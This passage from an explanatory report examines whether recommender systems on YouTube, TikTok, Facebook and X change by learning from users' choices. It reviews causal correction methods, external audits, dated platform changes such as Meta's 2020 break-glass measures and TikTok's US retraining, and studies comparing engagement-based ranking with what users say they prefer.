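Showing users randomly chosen videos can help researchers tell a change in the model from a change in its users. If people react to random videos in June as they did in May, but the model now gives a different list for the same user state and catalogue, a shift in preferences is an unlikely explanation. As with other forms of exploration, users see some videos they are less likely to want. They may also react differently in a feed full of random videos than in an ordinary one.

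If a platform can't show many items at random, it can try to correct its ordinary log. Suppose a video platform has 100 comedy fans, half of whom would click a certain video, and 100 other users, a tenth of whom would. The recommender shows the video to 90 fans, who click 45 times, and to 10 others, who click once. The log records 46 clicks in 100 showings, although only 30 percent of all users would click.

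Dividing each showing by its probability corrects this. The fans had a 90 percent chance of seeing the video and the others had a 10 percent chance, so each showing to a fan counts 1/0.9 times and each showing to one of the others counts ten times. The totals become 50 clicks among 100 fans and 10 among 100 others, which gives the correct rate of 30 percent.

*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) extends this idea to a recommender that retrains repeatedly. The paper assumes that past choices affect the next recommendations only through the preferences that the recommender has inferred. The operator knows how likely each recommendation is given those inferred preferences, so it can weight the data without knowing anything else about the users. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, this weighting removes the bias from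 training. Recommendations still influence which reactions the platform collects, but that influence no longer distorts the recommender's estimates of what users prefer.

The method requires every item to have some chance of reaching every user at some point, and a recommender that always shows the highest-scoring items doesn't provide that. In the locked-in example, no weight could correct the estimate for B once the platform had stopped showing it. The method also requires that recommending one item not affect how people react to others shown at the same time, which seems unlikely on a page where videos compete for attention. Its main version also assumes that people's reactions to an item don't change over time.

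Krauth and colleagues tested the method only in simulations, not on a live platform, though one simulation built its users and items from real MovieLens ratings. In a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, the correction reduced the average squared error in predicted ratings from 2.00 to 1.82, while the best earlier method they tested reduced it to 1.90. In most of their other comparisons, a model trained on randomly chosen items was even more accurate.

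The results on how similar users' recommendations became are less consistent. Krauth and colleagues compared a recommender trained on reactions to its own recommendations, which creates a feedback loop, with one trained on reactions to random items. In the simulation based on MovieLens, the feedback loop made users' recommendations more alike, and the correction reduced this effect. In a simulation based on the one by Chaney and colleagues, the feedback loop made them less alike, and the correction made them more alike.

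This doesn't contradict Chaney and colleagues, who compared repeated training with training once, but it does mean that growing similarity isn't proof of a feedback loop. Krauth and colleagues suggest that the type of model and the amount of data sometimes matter more. A model with better data may also recommend the same things to many people because they all like those things.

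## What audits and user studies from outside can detect

Researchers outside a platform can't assign its users to different versions of the recommender or choose what it trains on, so they have to work from what it shows. In a sock-puppet audit, automated accounts imitate users and record the recommendations they get. The researchers control everything the accounts do and can save whole lists of recommendations, including items nobody opens. But the accounts rarely behave much like people.

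In data donation, people give researchers the data that a platform holds on them, which they can download under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) notes that people's own accounts of what they do online can be unreliable, and that publicly available data mostly cover popular content. A download records what the user did, but not always what the platform offered. This matters less on TikTok, where the feed plays one video at a time and the viewing history is close to a list of what the app showed.

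Researchers can also run experiments on real people, either on the platform through a browser extension or in an app they have built.

### How a feed reacts to one account

In *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested YouTube's buttons for rejecting recommendations. The study was for Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, and had 22,722 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Depending on the volunteer's group, pressing it sent YouTube a dislike or another of the site's existing feedback signals. According to Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed*, the button did nothing for a control group.

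In a study of YouTube's user controls, no control stopped even half of the unwanted recommendations. "Don't recommend channel" stopped 43 percent, removing a video from the watch history stopped 29 percent, "Dislike" stopped 12 percent and "Not interested" stopped 11 percent, according to Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*. YouTube objected that the study ignored how its systems work, as infoDOCKET's *YouTube’s ‘Dislike’ Button Doesn’t Do What You Think* (2022) reported.

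In August 2022, after Mozilla's data ended in June, Liu, Wu and Resnick ran 140 automated accounts for *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023). They found that "Not interested" worked best, removing 88 percent of unwanted homepage recommendations on average. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics, such as antitheism, and then tried 40 times to get rid of the topic with a single method, such as pressing "Not interested" whenever the homepage showed a video on it.

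The gap between 11 and 88 percent is more likely to come from the studies' different designs than from YouTube fixing the button over the summer. Mozilla's volunteers could reject videos on any topic and then go on watching similar ones, while the automated accounts repeatedly rejected one topic and watched nothing in between.

Liu and colleagues also ran accounts that only refreshed the homepage in the second phase. These accounts let the researchers estimate how much a feed changes when its user does nothing. The share of recommended videos on each account's topic rose by 32 percent on average, but the rise wasn't statistically significant, since there were only five such accounts per topic and ten recommendations from each.

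A recommender with fixed parameters could have produced all of these results, since pressing "Not interested" changes the user state. "Don't recommend channel" may not involve the model. After accounts used it, at most 2 percent of their homepage recommendations came from channels they had rejected, which a simple filter would also achieve. Most audits can't rule out fixed parameters, because they measure how a feed reacts to one account's actions.

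More realistic automated accounts don't solve this problem. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) had automated accounts replay the viewing histories of real people from a panel of 87,988 Americans. For each of 125 histories, four accounts watched the same 60 videos. One account then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three, the counterfactual bots, chose only from YouTube's recommendations, for example by always playing the top recommendation beside the current video.

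On average, the counterfactual bots watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the account that copied the person. The gap was widest for people who watched the most far-right material. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that the recommender has, if anything, a moderating effect, at least since YouTube changed it in 2019. They treat a person's viewing as her preference, although she presumably found some of those videos through YouTube's recommendations.

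In a further experiment, accounts replayed 30 videos from a far-right viewing history and then switched to the history of someone who watched mostly moderate content. Far-right videos disappeared from the recommendations beside the current video after another 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. Hosseinmardi and colleagues call this "forgetting". The accounts watched several months' worth of videos in two or three days, and each video changed their user state, so the effect doesn't require the model to unlearn anything.

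The video being played may partly explain why the recommendations beside it changed quickly. Liu and colleagues reloaded the same video before and after using each account to try to remove a topic from its recommendations, and none of their methods significantly changed the recommendations beside that video. In the forgetting experiment, the accounts had switched to playing moderate videos, which may have had moderate recommendations beside them anyway. This would also explain why a longer far-right history slowed the change on the homepage but not beside the video.

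Histories donated by users leave the same ambiguity. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) analysed the first 1,000 videos in the histories of 220 TikTok users. The researchers counted a video as personalised if it met any of seven conditions, such as sharing a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos the user had liked. A little over half of the videos qualified. When they shuffled videos between users, about 20 percent still qualified, because unrelated videos sometimes share a hashtag. They estimate that TikTok personalises between 30 and 50 percent of videos.

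The recommender could have changed even though the personalised share stayed fairly level after the first 100 videos. Vombatkere and colleagues lined users up by how many videos they had seen, not by date. An update that reached everyone on the same day would fall at different points in different users' histories, and averaging over users would hide it.

They also conclude that liking and following are the main drivers of personalisation. The quarter of users with the most personalised feeds liked 14 percent of their videos, compared with 3 percent in the least personalised quarter. The measure probably produces part of this difference, because the feed of a user who likes more videos would look more personalised even if TikTok picked videos at random. Suppose any two videos have a 3 percent chance of sharing a hashtag. A random video then has about a 6 percent chance of matching at least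 one liked video if the user has liked two of the last 50, and a 19 percent chance if she has liked seven.

### Users who expect the recommender to learn

Automated accounts follow their scripts whatever the recommender does, but people may change their behaviour because they think it is tracking them. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657. Each person listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip them.

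The researchers told some participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and told the others that the study was about what music people like in general. Before the second session, they told a third of participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to how long they listened. The rest got no such information. The player chose every song in these sessions at random, so its recommendations couldn't explain differences between the groups.

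Participants told that likes and dislikes mattered used those buttons on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those told that listening time mattered. Some of this difference may arise because people in experiments often do what they think the researchers want. But the listening-time group also used the buttons less than the group given no information, although its instructions didn't mention the buttons. People who expected personal recommendations used the buttons on 3.6 more songs than people who didn't, and skipped more songs within the first five seconds.

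In a survey afterwards, some participants said they had given positive ratings to songs they disliked. One gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping to hear more punk. Others avoided clicking on things they enjoyed, browsed privately or kept several accounts. About 47 percent reported adjusting their behaviour in such ways on real platforms. That figure is rough, because Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across sessions.

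This study examines users rather than a recommender, but it affects how one interprets a platform's log. An insincere like trains a model just as a sincere one does, so it can also change what other people see. If a company announced that likes now counted for more, people might like more videos without any change in their tastes. Someone comparing donated histories from before and after the announcement could mistake the increase for a change in preferences.

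### Repeating a TikTok audit after three years

An audit that measures a feed once can't show whether the recommender changes, so researchers have to repeat it. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat earlier audits in January and February 2025. They mainly followed a 2022 audit by Boeker and Urman, along with the part of Vombatkere and colleagues' study that used automated accounts.

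The work took about nine person-months. Boeker and Urman's published code lacked essential parts, and the link to the other study's code did not work. The 2022 audit had also used accounts that showed interest in a sports event held around that time, which TikTok was unlikely to show three years later. About one in four items in the feed was now an advertisement and one in 20 was a livestream, and TikTok changed the structure of its web pages several times during the study.

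TikTok also banned five of the accounts towards the end of the audit and another 15 afterwards. In Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers couldn't run the audit there. They suspect that TikTok detected some of the accounts because of faulty proxy servers, which are meant to make an account appear to be in a particular country.

In each of 17 scenarios, the researchers ran two new accounts at the same time. Usually one account only watched videos, while the other also did something that might affect its feed, such as liking some videos or watching some for longer. Each account watched 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart.

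In one scenario, both accounts behaved identically, but the hashtags on the videos they were shown had an average similarity of only 10 percent, compared with 35 percent for identical accounts in the 2022 audit. Mosnar and colleagues suggest that TikTok now recommends more varied videos and explores more. Similarity averaged 11 percent across all pairs of control accounts with the same settings, but individual pairs ranged from 2 to 28 percent. In their comparison of countries, however, control accounts with the same settings scored between 25 and 38 percent, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

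The findings also differed on what drives personalisation. The earlier studies found that following a creator had the strongest effect, and that watching more than 75 percent of a video made little further difference. In 2025, watching had a stronger effect than following, and watching videos four times had a much stronger effect than watching them once.

TikTok may have changed its recommender in between, but Mosnar and colleagues found other possible reasons for the difference between the earlier and newer results. In one earlier set-up, accounts watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than other videos, which could have hidden the effect of watching. The newer results for likes and follows are also doubtful. When the researchers requested their accounts' data from TikTok under the GDPR, the viewing histories were almost complete, but most of the likes and follows were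 missing. The same happened with ordinary accounts that used only TikTok's website. If the recommender never received those likes, their weak effect isn't evidence of how it treats likes.

Whether longer watching appeared to personalize feeds also depended on the measure. A feed that becomes more personal should contain fewer hugely popular videos. The popularity of the videos shown fell by only 2 percent for accounts that watched randomly chosen videos for longer, compared with 38 percent for the control accounts. Longer watching therefore made feeds less personal as measured by popularity, but it made the two accounts' feeds diverge as measured by hashtags, though only by about two percentage points.

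Some of the earlier audit findings may have been wrong from the start, although the paper's subtitle, which refers to their "short-term validity", implies that they were right at the time and have since become outdated. Nobody can check, because the earlier teams didn't publish the videos their accounts had seen. Mosnar and colleagues have released their code and data, so the next team to repeat the audit can compare its results with theirs.

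### Rival explanations for a change

Even with complete records from both dates, a difference between them could have several causes besides learning from users' choices.

| Explanation | How it could change a feed | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| User state | The account has a longer or different history | New accounts at each date, all with the same history |
| Catalogue | Creators have added or deleted items | Comparing only items available at every date |
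| Season or news | People want different things for a while | Measuring at the same time of year for several years |
| Company edits | Engineers have changed the objective, the architecture or a filter | No outside design |
| Simultaneous tests | The accounts are in different groups of the company's A/B tests | Many accounts at each date, to average over the groups |
| Random variation | Exploration and chance alter every list | Several identical accounts at the same moment |

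Season is only partly a rival explanation. If people click on more umbrellas in a wet month and the recommender responds by showing more of them to everyone, it has learned from their choices, so the change passes the first section's test. An auditor looking for lasting drift would still want to exclude this change, since it may reverse when the weather improves. Measuring at the same time of year helps exclude seasonal effects, but excluding the effects of one-off news events requires measurements on many dates.

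Averaging over A/B tests has a similar limit. If a company tests a new ranking formula on a fifth of its users in June but not in March, the June average includes the effect of the new formula. Adding more accounts makes the June average more precise, but it doesn't remove the difference from March that the company's change caused.

Most of the audits above dealt with these problems by running control accounts at the same time. A new catalogue or a company edit normally affects both the control and test accounts, so it cancels out when researchers compare them. This method works well for measuring what a button does, but, as in an A/B test, it also cancels out any learned change common to both groups. To detect such a change, researchers have to compare results from different dates.

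### Accounts with a fixed history

Hosseinmardi and colleagues replayed each viewing history within a single study in early 2023. Another team could extend their method by recording one history exactly, including the videos, their order, how long the account watches each one and how long it pauses in between, and then replaying it on several dates.

Suppose the team wants to know whether a video platform's recommendations changed between March and June. In March it creates 50 new accounts with the same settings and location, and plays the same 60 videos on each. It then records each account's next 200 recommendations without opening any of them. In June the team repeats the procedure with 50 more new accounts. It can't reuse the March accounts, because the three-month gap in their histories might affect what the platform recommends. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cleared old accounts' histories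 between experiments, which is easier than creating new accounts, but outsiders can't be sure that clearing a history removes every trace of it.

The team should also request the accounts' data, as Mosnar and colleagues did, to check that the platform recorded the same history each time. If one of the 60 videos is gone by June, the history is no longer the same and the comparison fails, so it would be sensible to start with several histories built from videos that seem likely to stay online.

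The next step is to remove the effect of changes in the catalogue. Suppose an account's top five videos were A, B, C, D and E in March, and an account with the same history gets X, A, Y, B and C in June, where X and Y are new. The lists share only three videos, but those three are still in the same order, so the new videos may have just pushed D and E out of the top five. If the June list were X, B, Y, A and C, B would have overtaken A, which new videos alone wouldn't normally explain.

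A single pair of accounts is weak evidence, because identical accounts can get very different lists even on the same day. Suppose all the accounts get both A and B, and that A ranks higher for 35 of the 50 accounts in March but for only 20 of the 50 in June. That is a fall of 30 percentage points, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 19 points. The team would have to choose A and B in advance, since among thousands of pairs of items some will change this much by chance. It should also measure on several days in each month, to check that the difference between March and June is larger than the differences between days in the same month.

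Comparing only videos available at both dates creates another problem, because each video is three months older in June. Many recommenders favour recent items, so a fixed model could lower the score of a video from February much more than the score of one from 2015. The team can reduce this effect by comparing videos that were already several years old in March, but it would then learn little about how the platform treats new material, which is often what an auditor most wants to know.

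If the order still changes, the team has good evidence that the recommender's behaviour changed, but it doesn't know why. Measuring every week would help a little, because a slow drift would suggest retraining and a sudden jump for every history would suggest a company edit. Neither sign is reliable, since companies often introduce edits gradually and a recommender that trains online can react to a news event within hours. To tell retraining from an edit, the team would need the company's record of its edits or, better, copies of the model trained on different users' choices.

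Between March and June, the platform might also have become better at spotting automated accounts, and it might show suspicious accounts different videos without banning them. To an outside auditor, this would look like a change in the recommender. Donated histories could provide a partial check, because they come from real people, but no two people have the same history.

Even if the order within these lists doesn't change, the parameters may have changed in ways that don't affect the lists or that affect only people with other histories. A new account with a history of 60 videos may also be a poor guide to what the platform shows someone who has used it for ten years.

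Outside researchers could better test whether a recommender system learns from other users' choices by making some of those choices themselves. A team might select 40 pairs of obscure, unrelated videos and pick 20 of the pairs at random. One set of accounts would watch both videos in each of those 20 pairs. A separate set would watch only one video from each of the 40 pairs, then record how often the platform recommended the other. If it did so more often for the 20 chosen pairs than for the rest, the most likely reason would be that the system had learned from the first set of accounts. Seasonal trends, catalogue changes and the company's own edits to the system would affect both groups of pairs alike, because the team would compare them on the same day.

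The result still wouldn't show whether the parameters had changed or the platform had only updated a count of which videos people watch together. The platform might also discard views from accounts it suspects, so finding no effect would mean little. And the experiment would interfere with what real users see. Mosnar and colleagues tried to limit this risk by running few accounts, sticking to popular videos and undoing their likes and follows afterwards. An experiment with obscure videos would lose the protection of using popular ones, because a few dozen extra views can make a real difference to a video that hardly anyone watches.

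## Dated changes in deployed recommenders

Outside auditors who find that a feed has changed usually don't know what happened inside the company at the time. Some changes can be dated because the company announced them, an official inquiry disclosed them or a measurement suddenly jumped. For these changes, researchers can start from the date and ask whether the operator, new training data or users' choices caused the change.

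### Facebook's new ranking goal in 2018

On 11 January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would prioritize what friends and family share and show less non-advertising content from publishers and brands, according to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018). Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, confirmed in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* that the company had decided to shift the ranking towards connecting with people.

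Mosseri wrote in his post announcing the update that Facebook already ranked posts using signals such as how many people reacted to, commented on or shared them. It would now also predict which posts a user might want to interact with her friends about, and show those higher.

To separate the company's part in such a change from the users' part, suppose a recommender scores each post by adding the predicted chances of a click and a comment, each multiplied by a weight. A newspaper's post has a 30 percent chance of a click and a 2 percent chance of a comment, and a cousin's post has a 10 percent chance of each. If both weights are 1, the newspaper's post scores 0.32 and the cousin's 0.20. If the company raises the weight on comments to 5, the scores become 0.40 and 0.60, and the cousin's post moves to the top. The predictions did not change, so the company alone caused the switch.

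The newspaper might then start ending its posts with a provocative question. If readers comment more and the model, after further training, predicts an 8 percent chance of a comment, the newspaper's score rises to 0.70 and it ranks first again. This second switch depends on the publisher's new style, the readers' comments and the model's training, as well as on the company's weights. *Facebook edits feeds to bring less news, more sharing* (Ortutay, 2018, Associated Press) reported that the change could hurt news organisations, so publishers had good reason to adapt. Someone who compared feeds from before the announcement with feeds from a year later would have measured both kinds of change together.

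Even an announced change may not have a single date. Fortune reported that Facebook began changing the feed on the day of the announcement, while Mosseri wrote that the updates would arrive over the next few months. By 31 January, *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (Huddleston, 2018) had reported a fall in use. That fall can't show the full effect of updates that were still arriving, and it may partly reflect earlier updates.

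### Emergency measures during an experiment

In autumn 2020, academics and Meta, Facebook's parent company, tested how feed ranking affects people during an election campaign (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). They gave a random group of consenting users a feed with the newest posts first and left the others with the usual ranking. On Facebook, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in the usual feed than in the chronological one. Readers could easily conclude that Facebook's algorithm protects people from misinformation.

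But the usual feed changed during the experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Guess and colleagues did not report 63 temporary "break-glass" changes that Meta made to the ranking in that period. Meta designed the changes to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible immediately after the election on 3 November.

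Bagchi and colleagues used a separate data set from Meta to count how often people viewed links to more than a thousand news sources. They classed a source as untrustworthy if the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check judged its factual reporting mixed or worse. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the untrustworthy share of news views was about 24 percent lower than in the surrounding months. Ratings from another service, NewsGuard, gave similar results.

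A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose untrustworthy content made up 10 percent of the chronological feed, which would put its average share of the usual feed at 5.91 percent. Of the experiment's 91 days, 51 fell on or after election day. If the emergency measures cut the usual feed's share by 24 percent on those days and didn't affect the chronological feed, the usual feed's average without them would have been about 6.8 percent. The usual ranking would still have reduced untrustworthy content, but by 32 percent instead of 41.

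The two studies measured different things, so this is only a guide to the possible size of the effect. Guess and colleagues counted posts from users with two or more reports against them, while Bagchi and colleagues counted views of links that people had shared at least 100 times. The 24 percent figure also comes from a before-and-after comparison without a control group. The disputed election began in the same week as the measures, and people may have turned to established news outlets regardless of them. But Bagchi and colleagues note that election misinformation may also have surged, in which case the figure understates the measures' effect. The public doesn't know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect, so nobody outside Meta can match them to changes in the data.

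The original authors replied in an eLetter, an online response that *Science* published alongside the critique, as Courthouse News reported. Their paper had already acknowledged that the results might differ under another ranking system, which is a reasonable defence of the experiment itself. Both groups were studied over the same weeks, so randomisation still gives a fair comparison between a chronological feed and whatever ranking Meta was using at the time. The critique is a stronger objection to conclusions about Facebook's ranking in ordinary months, when the emergency measures weren't in force.

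Michael Wagner, the project's independent rapporteur, told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had publicly said it changed the algorithm, but that the researchers hadn't discussed this widely. Guess and colleagues had registered their plans in advance, but platforms have no duty to register changes to their algorithms. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could improve its ranking algorithm while it knows researchers are studying it.

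The same question applies to other papers from the collaboration. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) discusses one, published in July 2026, which found that most users rarely saw untrustworthy sources and that removing these sources didn't measurably change users' beliefs. The paper's evidence also comes from the 2020 election, so if the emergency measures reduced exposure to these sources, they may be one reason it was rare.

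### A jump in engagement on X

On X, researchers inferred a possible change from engagement figures alone, whereas in the Facebook cases they knew that the company had intervened. X's owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Donald Trump in a post there on 13 July 2024, shortly after an assassination attempt on Trump. Graham and Andrejevic compared engagement with Musk's account and other prominent accounts before and after that date. They also compared Republican-leaning accounts with Democrat-leaning ones. According to The Independent, the data covered more than 56,000 posts. Graham's later summary of the findings reported that after 13 July, views of Musk's posts rose by 138 percent, retweets by 238 percent and likes by 186 percent.

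The researchers describe the jump as a structural break, a point where the pattern in a series of measurements changes abruptly. The simplest test for one fits the data twice, first with a single average for the whole period and then with separate averages before and after a possible break date. The test repeats the second fit for every possible date and keeps the date with the smallest error.

Suppose an account gets 10, 12, 11 and 11 million views on four successive days, then 24, 26, 25 and 25 million on the next four. Using a single average of 18 million gives a total squared error of 396. Using separate averages of 11 and 25 million reduces it to 4, and moving the split by one day in either direction raises it to 138 or more. The break therefore falls between the fourth and fifth days. Because the test chooses the best of many dates, it must require a bigger improvement than a test of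 one date fixed in advance, or it would often find breaks in random noise.

The calculation uses only view counts, so it can't show why views rose. X's engineers might have boosted the account. The shooting and the endorsement might have made more people look for Musk's posts. The recommender might have learned from those people's clicks and shown the posts to others, or Musk might have begun posting about more popular subjects. Any of these could have produced the same eight numbers, and several could have happened at once.

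Comparing Musk with other accounts removes the effect of events that raised everyone's engagement equally, but not the effect of the endorsement, which was news about Musk in particular. A rise across all the accounts wouldn't be clear evidence of a change by X either. The report's abstract, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, takes the mid-July shift as a sign of "platform-level changes" that affected every account in the study, but an assassination attempt in an election year could also raise engagement with every political account. According to Infopackets' *X Boosted Elon Musk's Posts, Researchers Suggest*, Republican-leaning accounts gained more views than Democrat-leaning ones. That difference could reflect either a boost from X or greater interest in the Republican candidate.

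Views of Musk's posts grew to 2.38 times their earlier level and retweets to 3.38 times, so retweets per view rose by about 42 percent. Likes per view rose by about 20 percent. If X had only shown the posts to many more people, one might expect the average viewer to be less interested and these ratios to fall. The rise suggests that people had become more interested in the posts. It doesn't rule out a boost, since X could have shown the posts to Musk's most enthusiastic supporters, or boosted them while interest was also growing.

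Tech Policy Press' *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* calls the findings preliminary, and Graham and Andrejevic describe the bias as "potential". If X had saved its models from early and late July, it could settle much of the question by comparing how each ranked Musk's posts for the same users. If the rankings differed, X's record of code changes could help show whether engineers had added a boost or training had raised his scores.

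### Retraining TikTok in the United States

TikTok's American recommender is the closest example of a dated change in training data. A 2024 law required the app's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to give up control of TikTok's American operations or face a ban. In a December 2025 memo, the company promised that the buyers would retrain the algorithm on data from American users, and that users would have "the same experience as today", according to Fortune's *TikTok agrees U.S. joint venture deal with Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX* (2025). Both promises can be true only if users would notice little difference after the retraining.

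The new owners of TikTok in the US took over on 22 January 2026. Their founding announcement, Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, said the venture would "retrain, test, and update" the recommender on US user data and keep it in Oracle's US cloud. In early February, a TikTok spokeswoman said the algorithm had not changed since the takeover, according to NHPR's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026). On 6 March, the venture's general counsel wrote to the White House that the venture "is retraining, testing, and updating" the algorithm.

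These statements could both be true. The venture may have started retraining after the spokeswoman's comment, or she may have meant the recommender's design rather than its parameters. A company whose recommender trains continuously could truthfully say it hasn't changed the algorithm, even though the parameters change every minute.

By July, the government had begun to describe the work as finished, though not consistently. The Justice Department's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), a legal opinion that permits federal employees to use the app, states in its summary that the venture "has revised" the algorithm. However, its reasoning refers to a venture that "is revising" the software, and its evidence is the general counsel's letter from March, which describes work in progress. The opinion relies on this work to conclude that ByteDance did not develop the current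 app. None of these documents gives a date when a retrained model began choosing videos for the public.

They also leave open what retraining on US user data involves. The venture might have continued training ByteDance's model on new American data, in which case the recommender would probably keep much of what it had learned from users elsewhere. Or it might have started with random parameters and trained only on Americans' choices. That would come close to the earlier test for learning, because the new model would have learned from a different group of people. But if the venture also "updated" the design, a comparison of the old and new models would not separate the effect of the new design from the effect of the new data.

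After TikTok's U.S. takeover, users complained that it was suppressing videos about immigration raids, Jeffrey Epstein and the fatal shooting of Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. The best-known outside measurement tested for this kind of suppression. In *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (Good Authority, 2026), eight academics tracked public videos by keyword from 1 to 29 January. They compared political terms such as "ice" and "trump" with the non-political terms "recipe" and "oscar". If TikTok had suppressed politics on a large scale, posts and views for the political terms should have fallen while those for the others held steady.

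Posts on every topic, including recipes, dropped to almost zero on 25 January, and those about the immigration agency and the shootings recovered about a day later. Views also fell and then began to rise again. This pattern fits TikTok's explanation of a server outage, which began at about 4 a.m. Eastern time during a severe winter storm. The comparison with recipes is strong evidence against a sudden, broad ban on political videos. It can't rule out subtler changes, because the researchers saw total views, which don't show what the "For You" feed offered any particular user. Their data also ended a week after the takeover, possibly before the retraining began.

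Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how the retraining changed TikTok's recommendations. Researchers would have needed to record the feeds of accounts with a fixed history before and after the retraining. Benjamin Guinaudeau, an academic, told NPR that outsiders can't verify TikTok's statements about changes to its algorithm, although they could detect a change as large as the disappearance of all political content.

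Later changes will also be hard to attribute. ByteDance keeps 19.9 percent of the venture, and Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga* argues that Oracle can audit the algorithm but can't prevent updates that come from ByteDance's intellectual property. In a May 2026 letter to the venture, Senator Markey's office (2026) raised the possibility that ByteDance could disguise a malicious change to the algorithm as an urgent security update. A shift in American feeds could therefore come from American users' choices, the venture's engineers or ByteDance.

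### Why the known cases mostly involve decisions by people

Researchers can look for a sudden change by comparing the days just before and after it, when little else has had time to shift, but they can't do this for a gradual change. If the 24 percent fall in untrustworthy news views on Facebook had taken two years, it would have averaged about 0.26 percent a week. Nobody would notice that in any particular week if the figures also varied by 5 percent for ordinary reasons. The total would be clear after two years, but by then the catalogue, the users and the company's code would also have changed.

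A sudden change can still mislead people when two events occur close together. TikTok's outage came three days after the takeover, and many users blamed the new owners. Researchers could separate the two events because the outage also affected recipe videos. On X, the endorsement and the assassination attempt fell on the same day, and researchers had no comparably simple way to separate them.

Companies decided on the changes to Facebook in 2018 and 2020 and on the retraining of TikTok, and a decision may also lie behind the jump on X. But these cases are known because Facebook announced one change, a congressional committee investigated another, a law forced the sale that led to TikTok's retraining, and researchers had an obvious reason to watch Musk's account. Companies don't announce each routine training run that alters what people see. The public record would therefore consist mainly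 of changes that people decided on, even if learning from users caused most changes.

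## How learning from choices can cause harm

Recommenders are useful because they learn from users' choices, so a learned change isn't harmful in itself. But people sometimes click on things they would rather not have seen, and in a log these clicks look the same as clicks on things they value.

### What people click and what they say they want

Economists infer revealed preferences from what people do, and stated preferences from what people say when asked. Drivers slow down to look at a crash, but few would ask for a route with more crashes. A navigation app that treated slowing down as approval would send them past more crashes.

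*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap on Twitter, now called X. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that saved the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then read all of these tweets in random order and reported which emotions each one expressed, which emotions it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

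Twitter's ranking relied on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying or staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. The chronological list depended only on whom a person followed and when those accounts posted. Comparing the two therefore shows what the ranking added to people's decisions about whom to follow.

The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68 percent of the chronological ones. Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75 standard deviations. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the opposing political side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, people felt worse about the opposing side (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08).

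People still slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones, by 0.18. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, so the ranking succeeded by the company's measure even though it chose political tweets that people said they wanted less.

The data show that a recommender trained on engagement learns different preferences from the ones people report in surveys. A defender of the ranking could argue that clicks are the more accurate measure, since people may tell researchers they want civil debate because it sounds better than admitting they enjoy a fight. The data don't show which measure better reflects what people want.

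Ranking by what people say they want has drawbacks too. Milli and colleagues kept the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of roughly 20 they had rated. This list was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A version that broke ties between equally wanted tweets according to this hostility avoided the problem. Both tests used only about 20 tweets per person, half of them chosen for engagement, so they only roughly show what a platform could do with its full supply of posts.

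The audit compared two lists at one moment, so it measured the effect of a ranking but not any drift in the ranking's parameters. Some of the extra anger may come from how engineers weighted each kind of engagement. The long-run effect could be larger than the audit suggests, because people start to follow accounts that the ranking shows them and to write the kinds of posts it ranks highly, which over time also changes the chronological list.

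### How replies could feed a loop

A later study of X suggests how learning could widen the gap. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024. A language model labelled the values each post expressed, using a standard list of 19 that includes tradition, caring and conformity to rules. The researchers compared these values with participants' own using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order and −1 if one list reverses the other.

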